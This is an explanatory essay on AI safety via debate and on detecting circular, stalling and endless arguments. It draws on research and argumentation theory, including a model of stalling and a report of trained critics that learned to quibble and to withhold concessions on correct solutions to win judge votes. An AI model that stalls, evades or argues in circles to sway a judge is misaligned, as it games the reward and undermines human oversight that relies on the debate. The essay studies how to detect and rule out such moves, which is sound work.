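# Detecting circular, stalling and non-terminating exchanges between arguing AI systems

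## What are circular, stalling and endless exchanges?

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. A debater who is losing on the merits can still prolong the argument without making progress. It can support a claim with the claim itself, repeat itself, dodge questions, or raise new objections until time runs out. People have studied such moves in human disputes since at least Aristotle, who discussed begging the question. Since the 1970s, logicians and argumentation researchers have built formal models of dispute in which they can define some of these moves exactly.

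When nobody can write down the goal for an AI system, developers often train it by asking people which of its answers they approve of. This stops working once the answers are too complicated for people to assess. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed debate, in which a second AI system looks for the flaws. The two agents each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the more truthful and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs have done.

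OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) gives an example debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them makes a statement that the human can judge correctly, meaning that the other agent no longer expects to change the human's mind. The debate ought to end there, but a losing debater has little reason to stop, since another move carries no penalty and may change the verdict.

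OpenAI's first experiment largely avoided this difficulty. Two agents saw a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, which had to name the digit from six pixels. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. Every move revealed a real pixel, so neither agent could dodge a question the way agents arguing in ordinary language can.

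Debate in ordinary language has since had some success with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read AI debates about little-known technologies in which each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The readers' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not statistically significant.

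Developers can also turn the verdict into a training reward, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward; reward hacking is learning to exploit that judge's mistakes.) A model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the same model in a second role criticises it. A weaker model then judges the exchange eight times. The solver's reward is its share of the votes and the critic's is the remainder, so if the solver wins six of the eight votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Apart from penalties for length and format, nothing else affects the reward, so a debater earns the same for six votes won by answering every question as for six won by persistence.

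The word "debate" has another use in AI research, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish the two in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) formalizes a version in which they do this for a fixed number of rounds, and a majority vote over their last answers decides the result. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that 46.4% of such systems use majority voting, 20.6% continue until all the models agree, and 5.2% use weighted votes. The models usually work toward a joint answer rather than compete before a judge. None of them gains by stalling, though the group may still argue in circles or fail to agree.

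### The patch dispute

An argument consists of a claim and its grounds, which are the reasons the speaker offers for it. One argument supports another when it counts in the other's favour, and attacks the other when it counts against it. An attack may target the other argument's claim, one of its grounds, or the step from ground to claim. A challenge is a request for a ground, such as "why?" or "how do you know?", and the challenger has nothing to prove because they assert nothing.

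Suppose that a company must decide whether to install a software patch, and that the judge is a manager who cannot read code. AI system A argues that the patch is safe, and AI system B that it is not. A opens by saying that the patch is safe. B asks why, and A says that it passes its tests. B asks why anyone should trust the tests, and A says that their authors are careful. B asks how A knows this, and A says that they write safe patches like this one. A has now made four claims:

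1. The patch is safe.
2. The patch passes its tests.
3. The authors of the tests are careful.
4. The authors write safe patches like this one.

Claim 2 supports claim 1, but only if the tests can be trusted. Claim 3 gives a reason to trust them, and claim 4 supports claim 3. So far B has only challenged claims and has not attacked any.

### Four faults

Each of A's replies is acceptable on its own, because B asks for a ground and A gives one. But claim 4 restates claim 1, that this patch is safe, in other words. The argument is therefore circular, meaning that its conclusion is among its own grounds. A also begs the question, which means offering a ground that the other party cannot accept without already accepting the conclusion. If A had instead pointed to forty earlier patches by the same people, all of which ran for years without trouble, the argument would not be circular. The manager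 must remember all four claims to notice the problem, and will think A is doing well if they follow only the latest question and answer. The exchange also need not end, because B can ask again how A knows that this patch is safe, and A can answer again that it passes its tests.

Some evidence suggests that judges fail to penalise such moves. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to each judge one AI-written debate about who was the culprit in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic. It framed the case early with favourable information, used jargon, argued at greater length, or committed fallacies from a list of seven that includes begging the question. Taken together, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. If an AI judge's votes shifted as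 much, the reward scheme of Kenton and colleagues would give that side about 0.09 more reward per debate. The evidence on circular arguments in particular is weak. The estimate for fallacies alone was 7.1 points, with a confidence interval from −3.9 to 18.0, and it combines begging the question with six other fallacies. Liu and colleagues also kept only altered debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an ordinary fallacy may have a smaller effect.

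Bare repetition is cruder, because the debater restates a claim without supporting it. When asked why the patch is safe, A says that there is nothing dangerous in it. When asked again, A says that the company can install it without worry. Both answers reword claim 1 and give no reason to believe it. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, an early mathematical study of the proposal, Kovařík and Carey (2019) point out that a designer can automatically forbid the reuse of a particular string of words, but that a ban on rephrasing needs a judge to enforce it.

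Repetition uses up the judge's time and may also persuade the judge. People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four language models for this effect. Each model scrolled through five social media feeds, with one statement appearing in all five, and then rated that statement and three new ones. Repetition raised Gemma-3-4b's ratings of truth. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of truth, importance and interest, which suggests a general liking for the familiar. Llama-3.1-8B showed a small rise in truth ratings and a fall in other ratings, while GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth ratings and a mild scepticism toward repeated content. The models were playing social media users and no opponent could object to the repetition, so the result is weak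 evidence of how much a debater would gain. Because the effect varied between models, a designer has to test the particular model that will do the judging. If that model is susceptible, A may find it easier to repeat claim 1 than to find a ground for it.

A can also avoid answering. Suppose B asks whether the tests cover the case in which two people save the same file at once. A replies that it is unclear what B means by "cover", and asks why B had no complaint about last month's patch, which had fewer tests. The conversation then moves on without an answer to B's challenge.

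Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, saw a good deal of this in debates that OpenAI ran between people in the second half of 2019. The questions were physics puzzles, and one debater in each pair had to defend a wrong answer. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the iceberg had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and then asked a different question, which Barnes and colleagues read as stalling. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions and objections had been answered, and many debates turned into two people repeating slightly different versions of their best point. The format remained unreliable even with able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. These are a team's impressions from its own trials, without counts,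 but the team was trying to make debate work and had no motive to exaggerate. This is a problem for training because the reward arrives only once, at the end, and an evasion lowers A's reward only if the manager still remembers the open question when voting.

Endless new objections are more often a fault of the attacking side. Suppose that A has a good argument this time, because an outside laboratory has checked the patch. B objects that the laboratory used only new computers, and A shows that it used old ones as well. B then objects that nobody tried the patch in a leap year. A answers that too, and B moves on to the translated menus. B never repeats an objection or dodges a point, and each objection seems relevant. This fault is the hardest of the four to establish, because a careful B with many real defects to report would look much the same for the first several turns.

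Kovařík and Carey built a small model of stalling. A world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. A move reveals the true value of one feature, and the judge keeps a running estimate of the answer, f. They then multiply f by a stalling function S(x, y) of two further features. S is 0 if x is exactly 1 and y is not, and 1 otherwise. Before x is revealed, the judge's estimate ignores the possibility that x is exactly 1 because it is so improbable. Suppose x and y are both 1. When the dishonest debater reveals x, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn revealing y to restore it. In a harsher version, each such objection takes k turns to answer. An honest debater with N turns can then answer at most N/k objections, and doing so leaves none for the original question. Stalling works in this model even though repetition is forbidden and debaters are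 assumed not to lie, because the judge could catch them.

The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained drifted in this direction. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. Late in training it rarely did, even when the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It had learned the useful habit of pointing out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers were meant to be real or complex. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the eight votes, but they sometimes won a few, which still raised the critic's reward of 1 − r. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critiques grew long and the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, and debate then reduced reward hacking compared with training the solver alone before the same judge. The critic spoke only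 once in the main experiments, so the limit only had to restrain objections within a single speech. Repeated objections over many turns would need some other restraint.

### What a turn limit settles

Capping the number of turns, each of finite length, guarantees termination, meaning that every exchange the rules allow ends after finitely many moves. But the cap gives no reason to prefer either side. If the patch dispute stops after A's fourth claim, A has the last word, and B would have needed one more turn to point out the circle. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a multi-agent procedure in which models exchange solutions until more than half of them agree. If they reach the last round without a majority, the system picks one of the remaining answers at random. Few people would accept a random verdict from a judge, and how to score an unfinished debate is a separate problem.

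A turn limit can also produce the wrong winner when neither debater has misbehaved. Kovařík and Carey prove that N turns for each side are enough when the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them without help. When the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be the maximum possible. Suppose the patch is safe only if all ten of its parts are sound, and showing that a part is sound takes one turn. A needs ten turns to show that the patch is safe, and B can avoid helping by talking about something else. With nine turns each, A can lose even though the patch is safe and B has said nothing false.

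More turns do not always help. On programming and logic problems, Elasky and colleagues found that leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's performance, because a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra turn for the solver helped when the judge had been weakened, but saw no advantage with the ordinary judge. Some questions also remain unresolved until the last move, however long the debate is. For example, if the answer depends on whether the number of faulty parts is odd or even, a judge who knows the condition of nine parts out of ten still has no evidence for either answer.

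The state of the argument itself can show when to stop in one favourable case, where each piece of evidence is independent of the others, their weights simply add up, and both debaters play their strongest pieces first. If a debater's latest piece had strength s and n turns remain, that debater can add at most n × s. Once this is too little to change the winner, the judge can end the debate without affecting the result. Arguments about patches and holidays rarely come with weights, and Kovařík and Carey had no comparable test for debates in general. They listed stalling, along with manipulation, collusion and selective evidence, as a misbehaviour that debate might produce and that designers would need ways to detect. They tentatively suggested measuring whether the exchange leaves the judge better able to pass an exam on the subject. They also suggested a further debate on whether a debater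 is arguing fairly, but warned that this debate might be harder to judge than the original question.

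## When is a circular argument a bad one?

A's argument in the patch dispute returns to its own conclusion, which no rule of deductive logic forbids. An argument is deductively valid when its conclusion cannot be false while its premises, the grounds it starts from, are true. "The patch is safe, therefore the patch is safe" meets this condition. Any fault must lie elsewhere, and Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, looks for it in how a speaker uses the argument.

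The philosopher Richard Robinson denied in 1971 that circular argument is a fallacy. In his view, one can object to an argument only on the grounds that its conclusion does not follow or that a premise is untrue.

An older worry is that every valid argument is circular. Edwards (1997), in *Pathological Circularity*, traces it from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus to John Stuart Mill. The reasoning is that anyone who rejects a conclusion will also reject premises that lead to it, and anyone who accepts the premises has already granted the conclusion. In his 1969 logic textbook, Howard Kahane called a proof of God's existence from the Bible circular, but conceded that all valid arguments were just as circular. Later editions omit the concession. An account of bad circularity therefore has to explain what is wrong with A's argument without implying that ordinary deduction has the same fault.

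### When a premise repeats the conclusion

On the simplest account, an argument is circular when one of its premises is equivalent to its conclusion. If "equivalent" means identical, A's argument is not circular, because claim 4 (the authors write safe patches like this one) includes claim 1 but also mentions the authors and their other patches. If it means logically equivalent, some legitimate arguments count as circular. For example, x² − 5x + 6 = 0 is logically equivalent to "x is 2 or 3", so the ordinary algebra used to get from one to the other would be circular.

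Mckeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, calls an argument propositionally circular when a premise expresses the same proposition as the conclusion, even if the wording differs, as in "Sam Clemens lived in Hartford, therefore Mark Twain lived in Hartford." An argument begs the question if its conclusion is among its direct premises or its indirect ones, which are claims that the listener accepts, or would have to accept, as support for a premise. In the patch dispute, claim 2 is a direct premise for claim 1, and claims 3 and 4 are indirect ones.

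This still doesn't quite show that A is arguing in a circle, because Mckeon is strict about what counts as the same proposition. On this view, "Kelly lives in Concord and she works in Bristol" expresses a single proposition, so inferring from it that Kelly lives in Concord isn't circular. By the same standard, claim 4 is a different proposition from claim 1. *Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998) handles such cases by letting the challenger split the compound claim. B can grant that the authors have written other safe patches and ask again what shows that this one is safe. A then has only claim 1 left to offer.

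"P, therefore P" is a valid argument, but Mckeon argues that nobody can use it to infer P. To infer a conclusion is to accept it because one accepts the premises, and no belief can cause itself. Since the hearer has no inference to make, good or bad, Mckeon doubts that begging the question is a mistake in reasoning at all. A circular text can still persuade in another way. The philosopher Roy Sorensen's example is, roughly, "Some arguments are in black ink, therefore some arguments are in black ink." A doubter who sees this printed in black ink should be convinced, because the argument is itself an instance of its conclusion.

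### When a premise rests on the conclusion

A premise may look nothing like the conclusion and still depend on it. Walton discusses a textbook case in which a bank manager asks Smith for a credit reference and Smith offers his friend Jones. When the manager asks how the bank can know that Jones is trustworthy, Smith says he can assure the manager of it. No sentence in the exchange repeats another, but the manager can trust Jones only by first trusting Smith. Similarly, claim 3 in the patch dispute, that the people who wrote the tests are careful, is not about this patch, but A's only support for it is claim 4, which includes claim 1.

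Philosophers disagree about whether begging the question depends on what the listener believes. Under David Sanford's 1972 definition, an argument begs the question if the listener believes a premise only because they already believe the conclusion, or would believe it only for that reason. *Begging the Question as a Formal Fallacy* (Garbacz, 2002) quotes and formalises this definition. John Biro wanted a test that did not depend on anyone's psychology. He required a premise to be more knowable than the conclusion, so it must be possible to know the premise without knowing the conclusion. Claim 3 passes this test because anyone could learn from the authors' past work that they are careful. Claim 4 fails it because nobody can know that the authors write safe patches like this one without knowing that this one is safe.

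*Wilson On Circular Arguments* sides with Biro. It is often hard to find out why a person believes something, and there may always be a reason they haven't mentioned, so the paper proposes judging only the grounds that people put forward. This rule is sensible for grading an essay but works less well for a debate before a particular judge. Suppose the manager has never heard of the authors and would think them careful only once convinced that the patch is safe. Then even claim 3 begs the question for this manager, although other people could learn about the authors in some other way.

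Garbacz shows that a listener-based test would need as input the listener's beliefs, their rules of inference, and any limit on the number of steps they can follow. An argument begs the question against a listener who can reach one of its premises only by way of its conclusion. Suppose a listener believes "((p and q) and r) and s" and can remove only the last item at each step. They reach "(p and q) and r" after one step, but need three to reach p. If their limit is one step, an arguer cannot use p as a premise, even though it follows from the listener's beliefs. A manager who can't read code is in this position when the source code settles whether the patch is safe.

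The word "only" causes difficulty in any such definition. The philosopher Kent Wilson objected that people can come to know a claim in indefinitely many ways, so the conclusion will rarely be the only evidence for a premise. This objection is strong if "only" covers every way anyone could come to know the premise, but much weaker if "only" covers just the ways available to one judge, with that judge's information, during one debate.

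### When the audience will not grant the premise

Edwards argues that what makes an argument beg the question is not circularity itself but dependence on an assumption that the audience will not accept without further argument. This deals with Mill's worry, because a valid argument from shared assumptions does not beg the question. It also explains what is wrong with claim 4, which the manager has no reason to accept.

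But this covers too much. If A says that an outside laboratory has checked the patch and the manager doesn't believe it, A's premise is unsupported, but A can repair the argument by producing the laboratory's report. To repair claim 4, A would have to show in some other way that the patch is safe, and would then no longer need claim 4.

*Question-Begging Under A Non-Foundational Model of Argument* (Suber, 1994) treats arguments as showing which claims stand or fall together, rather than as establishing conclusions. "P, therefore P" shows that P stands or falls with itself, which is true and harmless. But people also use arguments to persuade, and a question-begging argument is pointless for that purpose, because anyone who rejects its conclusion must, to be consistent, also reject the premise that restates it. By contrast, a manager who doubts the patch would need a separate reason to doubt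 the laboratory.

I think this is the best reply to Robinson. An argument can be valid and have only true premises, yet still give a particular listener no reason to change their mind. Suber says only that such arguments *ought* not to persuade. They sometimes do, especially when the circle is large or well disguised, so the fact that a judge was persuaded is no evidence that the argument was sound.

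If the fault depends on the listener, the same argument can be circular for one person and not for another. Sgaravatti allows for this in *Petitio Principii* by defining circularity relative to a body of evidence. On this definition, an argument is circular if someone with that evidence must already have a justified belief in the conclusion to have justified beliefs in the premises.

### Arguments and explanations

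Some circular answers are meant to explain something rather than prove it. In an example from Walton, someone asks an economist why a state is in recession, which nobody doubts. She says that people are leaving because taxes are too high. When asked why taxes are so high, she says that many people are out of work because of the recession. Her answer is circular because the economy contains a feedback loop, and describing that loop helps the listener understand the recession.

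According to Walton, an argument is meant to remove a listener's doubt, using premises that the listener accepts or can come to accept. An explanation should help a listener understand something they already believe. A circular explanation can fail too. For example, saying that melatonin makes people sleep because it has "dormative powers" only repeats that it makes people sleep.

Circular arguments in a transcript are hard to judge because someone who asks "why?" may want either an explanation of a fact or a reason to believe it. Suppose the manager already believes that the company's patches are safe and wants to know how the developers manage it. A could reply that thorough tests keep faults rare, and that rare faults leave the developers time to write thorough tests. This reply is informative as an explanation, but it would prove nothing to a manager who doubted that the patches were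 safe.

Experiments that the psychologist Lance Rips published in 2002 show how people judge such exchanges. In one of the dialogues, which Walton reproduces, Allen wants the city of Evanston to ban the demolition of its old warehouses. Beth asks for a justification, and Allen says that they are architecturally valuable. When she asks why, he says that older buildings give the town its distinctive character. In one version of the dialogue, Beth then asks why the warehouses give the town character. In the other, she asks why Allen personally likes them. Both times, Allen answers that the warehouses are architecturally valuable. He is using the claim to support itself in the first version, but the repetition is harmless in the second because it answers a new question.

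Rips varied whether a claim was repeated, whether the repetition fell within the same line of justification, and whether the claim rested on information that both speakers accepted. Participants judged whether the arguments were circular and whether they were reasonable. Their judgments of circularity depended heavily on repetition and on the claim's place in the argument, but hardly at all on whether the speakers agreed about the underlying information. People can evidently distinguish circular arguments from mere repetition. But a detector trained on people's judgments of circularity would mostly detect an argument's structure, and would be little help in determining whether the listener had independent grounds for the premises, which is what Sanford and Sgaravatti think matters.

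Walton's reservation about the materials is that "Why are they so valuable?" could be a request for proof or for an explanation, and the dialogue mixes the two. Some participants may therefore have judged Allen's proof and others his explanation.

People also differ in how readily they accept circular arguments. The Psychologist, a magazine, describes a study in which children and adults chose between a speaker who gave an eyewitness account and one who argued in a circle. Participants aged three and over believed the eyewitness more often, but a minority of the four- and five-year-olds and of the adults chose the circular argument every time.

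### How much force can a circular argument have?

So far an argument has either begged the question or not. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford treat the strength of an argument as a matter of degree. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006), belief in a claim is a probability, and an argument is strong to the extent that it should change that probability. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. For a hypothesis H and evidence e,

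P(H | e) = P(e | H) P(H) / [P(e | H) P(H) + P(e | not H) P(not H)].

The argument "God exists, because God exists" provides no evidence, so it doesn't change the probability that God exists. Hahn and Oaksford conclude that such an argument is as weak as an argument can be, even though it is valid.

Other circular arguments include some evidence. Physicists infer that electrons exist from tracks in a cloud chamber, and they identify the tracks as electron tracks because they believe electrons exist. Hahn, Oaksford and Corner (2005), in *Circular arguments, begging the question and the formalization of argument strength*, extended the Bayesian analysis to circular reasoning to separate good circular arguments from bad ones.

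Suppose, in the patch dispute, that A points to a green test result and says the pass is genuine, not the product of lax tests, because the patch is safe. A's reading of the evidence now depends on the conclusion. The manager starts with a 50% probability that the patch is safe and knows that a safe patch always passes. If x is the probability that an unsafe patch would also pass, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + x).

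| Chance that an unsafe patch passes (x) | Probability of safety after the green result |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 91% |

A says the same thing in every row, but how much it should persuade the manager depends on x. The manager has to learn x without assuming that this patch is safe, for example from how often the tests have passed faulty patches before.

I think the green result alone moved the manager's estimate from 50%, and A's circular remark contributed nothing. But the calculation also shows that a circular defence of a piece of evidence doesn't cancel the evidence. A judge who threw out everything A said because part of it was circular would throw out the test result too.

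Going round a circle does harm when it leads the manager to count the same evidence more than once. With x at 50%, the green result should double the odds that the patch is safe only once, from 1:1 to 2:1. If the manager counts it again each time A returns to it, the odds rise to 4:1 and then 8:1, and the probability rises from 67% to 80% and then 89% without any new evidence.

Hahn and Oaksford distinguish how much an argument changes a belief from how strong the belief is afterwards. A more sceptical manager who started at 10% would reach only 18% after the same green result. The two managers disagree about the patch but can agree that the result doubled the odds.

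Critics such as Walton object that people can rarely put exact numbers on their premises. Hahn and Oaksford reply that a coarse scale is often enough, such as five points from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", and that one can check whether the answer changes when the numbers do. A more serious limitation for debate seems to be that real listeners, unlike an ideal Bayesian reasoner, don't recognise every restatement at once. Mckeon allows that the argument about Clemens and Twain can inform somebody who didn't know they were the same man. A judge who can't follow the technical material may likewise learn something from a restatement.

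### Harmless circles

Two claims can also support each other without either being redundant. Suber imagines two chroniclers who independently describe the trial of Socrates. If their accounts agree, each gives us a reason to believe the other. Similarly, suppose two laboratories test the patch, and each would pass an unsafe patch half the time. If their errors are independent, an unsafe patch has a 25% chance of passing both tests, and two passes should raise the manager's confidence that the patch is safe from 50% to 80%. If the second laboratory merely copied the first one's report, that confidence should rise only to 67%, though the two reports might read the same in either case.

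Explanations can support each other too. A theory that accounts for the orbits of the planets becomes more believable when it also accounts for the tides. Suber calls this vouching, meaning that a large and coherent body of claims gives some reason to accept each of its members. Size matters here as it does for dictionaries, which define all their words using other words in the same dictionary and are helpful when large but would be useless if tiny.

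The mutual support among A's claims does little to help its case. There are only four claims, and Suber admits that a rival story can be just as coherent. B could say, as coherently as A, that the patch is unsafe, that the tests prove nothing, that the tests' authors are careless, and that those authors write unsafe patches like this one.

A circular argument is also harmless when one of its claims has independent support. Walton describes a chain of referrals in which each source vouches for the next and the last vouches for the first, but an outside source independently supports one of them. The chain is circular but doesn't seem to beg the question. If the manager knows of forty earlier patches by the same authors that ran without trouble, claim 3 has such support. The argument then holds without A's appeal to claim 4.

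### What a detector would have to know

A program could find the loop in A's four claims by drawing an arrow from each ground to the claim it supports and following the arrows, provided it recognised claim 1 inside claim 4. To find out whether the loop matters, it would also have to set aside the conclusion and everything the judge believes only because of it, and then check whether the judge still had reason to accept the premises.

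A manager who knows about the forty earlier patches has independent grounds for believing that the authors are careful, so for that manager A's argument has a sound core. For a manager who reads the same transcript but has never heard of the authors, the argument begs the question.

Suppose the third manager already accepts claim 3, that the authors are careful, but only because a salesman said that this patch was safe and that only careful people could have written it. Once the safety of the patch is in doubt, the manager has no reason left to believe claim 3. A detector with a list of the manager's beliefs would still find claim 3 on it and not flag the argument. The detector would also need the manager's reasons for those beliefs, and neither the beliefs nor the reasons are in the transcript. The debaters could ask for them, and some formal dialogue rules require a public record of what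 each party has accepted, but a record of acceptances alone would not distinguish the third manager from the first.

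## How can dialogue rules prevent question-begging?

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed keeping a public record of what each party has accepted. Each party has a commitment store, a list of the statements it has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. Any move may change these lists, and the rules refer to them, so anyone who can read the lists can check whether a move is legal. Moore and Hobbes (1996), in *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories*, give Hamblin's general definition from 1971 of a dialectical system as a triple ⟨P, L, K⟩, where P is the set of participants, L is the set of things they may say, and K is the set of legal dialogues. Later writers have looked for rules that would make begging the question illegal.

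Commitments are different from beliefs. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) gives the example of a defendant who maintains their innocence in court while knowing they are guilty. This distinction makes the method convenient for machines, because nobody has to settle what a program believes, or whether it believes anything. Hamblin also allowed a commitment store to contain contradictions, because a rule against them would assume that people notice even the remote consequences of what they have said.

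Most systems use some version of five moves. The effects and replies below follow Prakken's survey.

| Move | Usual effect on the speaker's store | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Assert P | adds P | challenge P, assert the opposite, or concede P |
| Question P ("is P true?") | none | assert P, assert the opposite, or decline to commit |
| Challenge P ("why P?") | none | give grounds for P, or withdraw P |
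| Concede P | adds P | none needed |
| Withdraw P | removes P | none needed |

### Two rules against circles

Hamblin's basic game allows circular arguments. Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, studied the simplest interesting case, with players called White and Black. White asks "why P?" and Black answers "Q, and if Q then P". White asks "why Q?" and Black answers "P, and if P then Q". Black can make the circle as long as they like by putting more statements between P and Q.

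They considered two rules that Hamblin had discussed. The first lets a player ask "why P?" only if the other player is committed to P and the asker is not. The second requires any grounds offered in reply to be commitments of both players already. Together these rules stop the circle at White's second question. Black can offer Q only if White already accepts it, and in that case White may not ask "why Q?". The rules also make arguments harder to build. In the patch dispute, A could not cite the test results until B had accepted them.

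The rules also fail if players can withdraw commitments. Suppose White initially accepts Q. White asks "why P?", Black cites Q, and White accepts P. Later White withdraws Q and asks "why Q?". Black cites P, which White now accepts, and White accepts Q again. Every move is legal, but Black has used Q to prove P and P to prove Q.

Woods and Walton were unsure whether this is a fallacy. They compared the game with the logician Saul Kripke's model of growing knowledge, in which a statement stays verified once anyone has verified it. In that model, they suggested, an argument avoids begging the question only if its conclusion is established later than its premise. Black's second argument fails this test, because Q was established before P. But the test assumes a cumulative system, in which a statement never leaves a store once it has entered. Hamblin's game is not cumulative. White may change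 their mind about Q, so one could say White has merely vacillated.

Walton later argued that the circle is harmless because White cancels Black's first argument by withdrawing Q. Black is then free to argue for Q from P, which White still accepts. This seems right only if White has some other reason to accept P. If Q was the only reason, White should have given up P as well. The store doesn't show whether Q was the only reason, because it lists statements without the grounds for them. Woods and Walton tried counting P as grounded on Q whenever a player accepts P immediately after the other player offers Q in its support. They rejected this definition because White might have had other grounds for P all along or found some since.

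Designers could forbid withdrawal, as Hamblin did in a formal version of the older Obligation Game. That would be a poor rule for a debate meant to find the truth, because a debater who noticed a mistake could not take it back.

### Mackenzie's system DC

The philosopher Jim Mackenzie kept withdrawal and changed what a challenge does. The title of his 1979 paper, *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*, refers to the difficulty that Woods and Walton had raised. The rules below are those of the game DC as set out in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"* (Yuan, Moore and Grierson, 2003), with some later amendments by Moore.

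Both stores start empty. When a player asserts P, P is added to both players' stores, because silence implies consent. A hearer who disagrees must withdraw or challenge P. If a player asserts Q in answer to "why P?", both stores gain Q and "if Q then P".

A challenge to P changes both stores. The hearer's store gains P if it was not already there, so the hearer has to defend it. The challenger's store loses P and gains the entry "why P?", which records that the challenger has asked for grounds. In most other systems a challenge changes neither store.

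A player who hears "why P?" has three legal answers:

- withdraw P;
- assert a statement that the challenger does not have under challenge;
- demand that the challenger resolve a conflict, if the challenger's own commitments immediately imply P.

The last answer applies when a challenger doubts something they have in effect already granted. If B accepts that the laboratory approved the patch, and that anything the laboratory approves is safe, A can point to these two commitments instead of arguing. B must then give up one of them or accept that the patch is safe. The word "immediately" limits this answer to single-step inferences. From p, "if p then q" and "if q then r", q follows immediately but r does not. Mackenzie proposed identifying these steps by observing which inferences people find it bizarre to deny.

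A statement under challenge cannot serve as a ground because the challenger has publicly declined to accept it without a reason. The "why P?" entry stays in the store no matter how many moves follow, so the rule blocks a circle of twenty steps as easily as a circle of two. A judge who has lost track of the argument could check the store instead of having to remember where the argument began.

### The patch dispute under DC

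In the patch dispute, B's second question is why anyone should trust the tests. B is questioning the step from passing the tests to being safe, not the test results. DC can represent this because A's previous answer put that step into both stores as a conditional statement. The last two rows of the table continue the dispute beyond A's fourth claim.

| Move | Change to B's store | Legal? |
|---|---|---|
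| 1. A asserts claim 1 (the patch is safe) | gains claim 1 | yes |
| 2. B challenges claim 1 | loses claim 1, gains "why 1?" | yes |
| 3. A answers with claim 2 (it passes its tests) | gains claim 2 and "if 2 then 1" | yes |
| 4. B challenges "if 2 then 1" | loses that conditional, gains a challenge to it | yes |
| 5. A answers with claim 3 (the tests' authors are careful) | gains claim 3 and "if 3, then if 2 then 1" | yes |
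| 6. B challenges claim 3 | loses claim 3, gains "why 3?" | yes |
| 7. A answers with claim 4 (they write safe patches like this one) | gains claim 4 and "if 4 then 3" | **only if claim 4 counts as a new statement** |
| 8. B challenges claim 4 | loses claim 4, gains "why 4?" | yes |
| 9. A answers with claim 1 | none | **no** |

If the record-keeper recognises that claim 4 restates claim 1, the first illegal move is move 7, because B's store has contained "why 1?" since move 2. If the record-keeper records claim 4 as a new statement, A's original four claims are all legal, and the first illegal move is move 9.

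By then, claims 1, 3 and 4 are all under challenge. Claim 2 is not, but DC also forbids asserting anything already in both stores, so A can't return to the test results either. A must withdraw claim 4 or say something new. DC therefore stops this loop, although one round later than a careful reader would.

### Innocent moves that DC forbids

Yuan and colleagues tested DC by having two programs debate capital punishment under its rules. The programs picked their moves at random from those their strategies suggested, and a referee program rejected illegal ones. The programs made 258 legal moves in four debates, and the researchers judged 19 of them fallacious. The referee made 35 rulings against moves, and the researchers thought 24 of them wrong. The individual cases show where the rules go wrong, but the totals cover several faults besides question-begging and rest on the researchers' own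 judgement. Because the programs picked moves at random, the totals are also poor evidence of how often a debater trying to win would exploit the rules.

In one case, a program asked the other whether capital punishment was acceptable. Earlier assertions had put both "acceptable" and "not acceptable" into each program's commitment store, so the referee rejected both "yes" and "no" as repetition. The only legal answer was "I am not sure about it." A debate between opposite answers would have this problem from the start. If A says that the patch is safe and B says that it is unsafe, each is committed to both statements, and A can demand that B resolve a contradiction A's assertion helped to create.

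In another case, a program answered a challenge to a statement and its opponent raised no further objection. When the program later used that statement as a ground for something else, the referee rejected it as question-begging because the old challenge was still in the opponent's store. This would be a serious defect in a contest, because a single question could disable a good argument. Suppose B asks why A thinks the authors are careful, and A cites their forty trouble-free patches. Even if B has no answer and changes the subject, A can never again use the authors' care as a ground.

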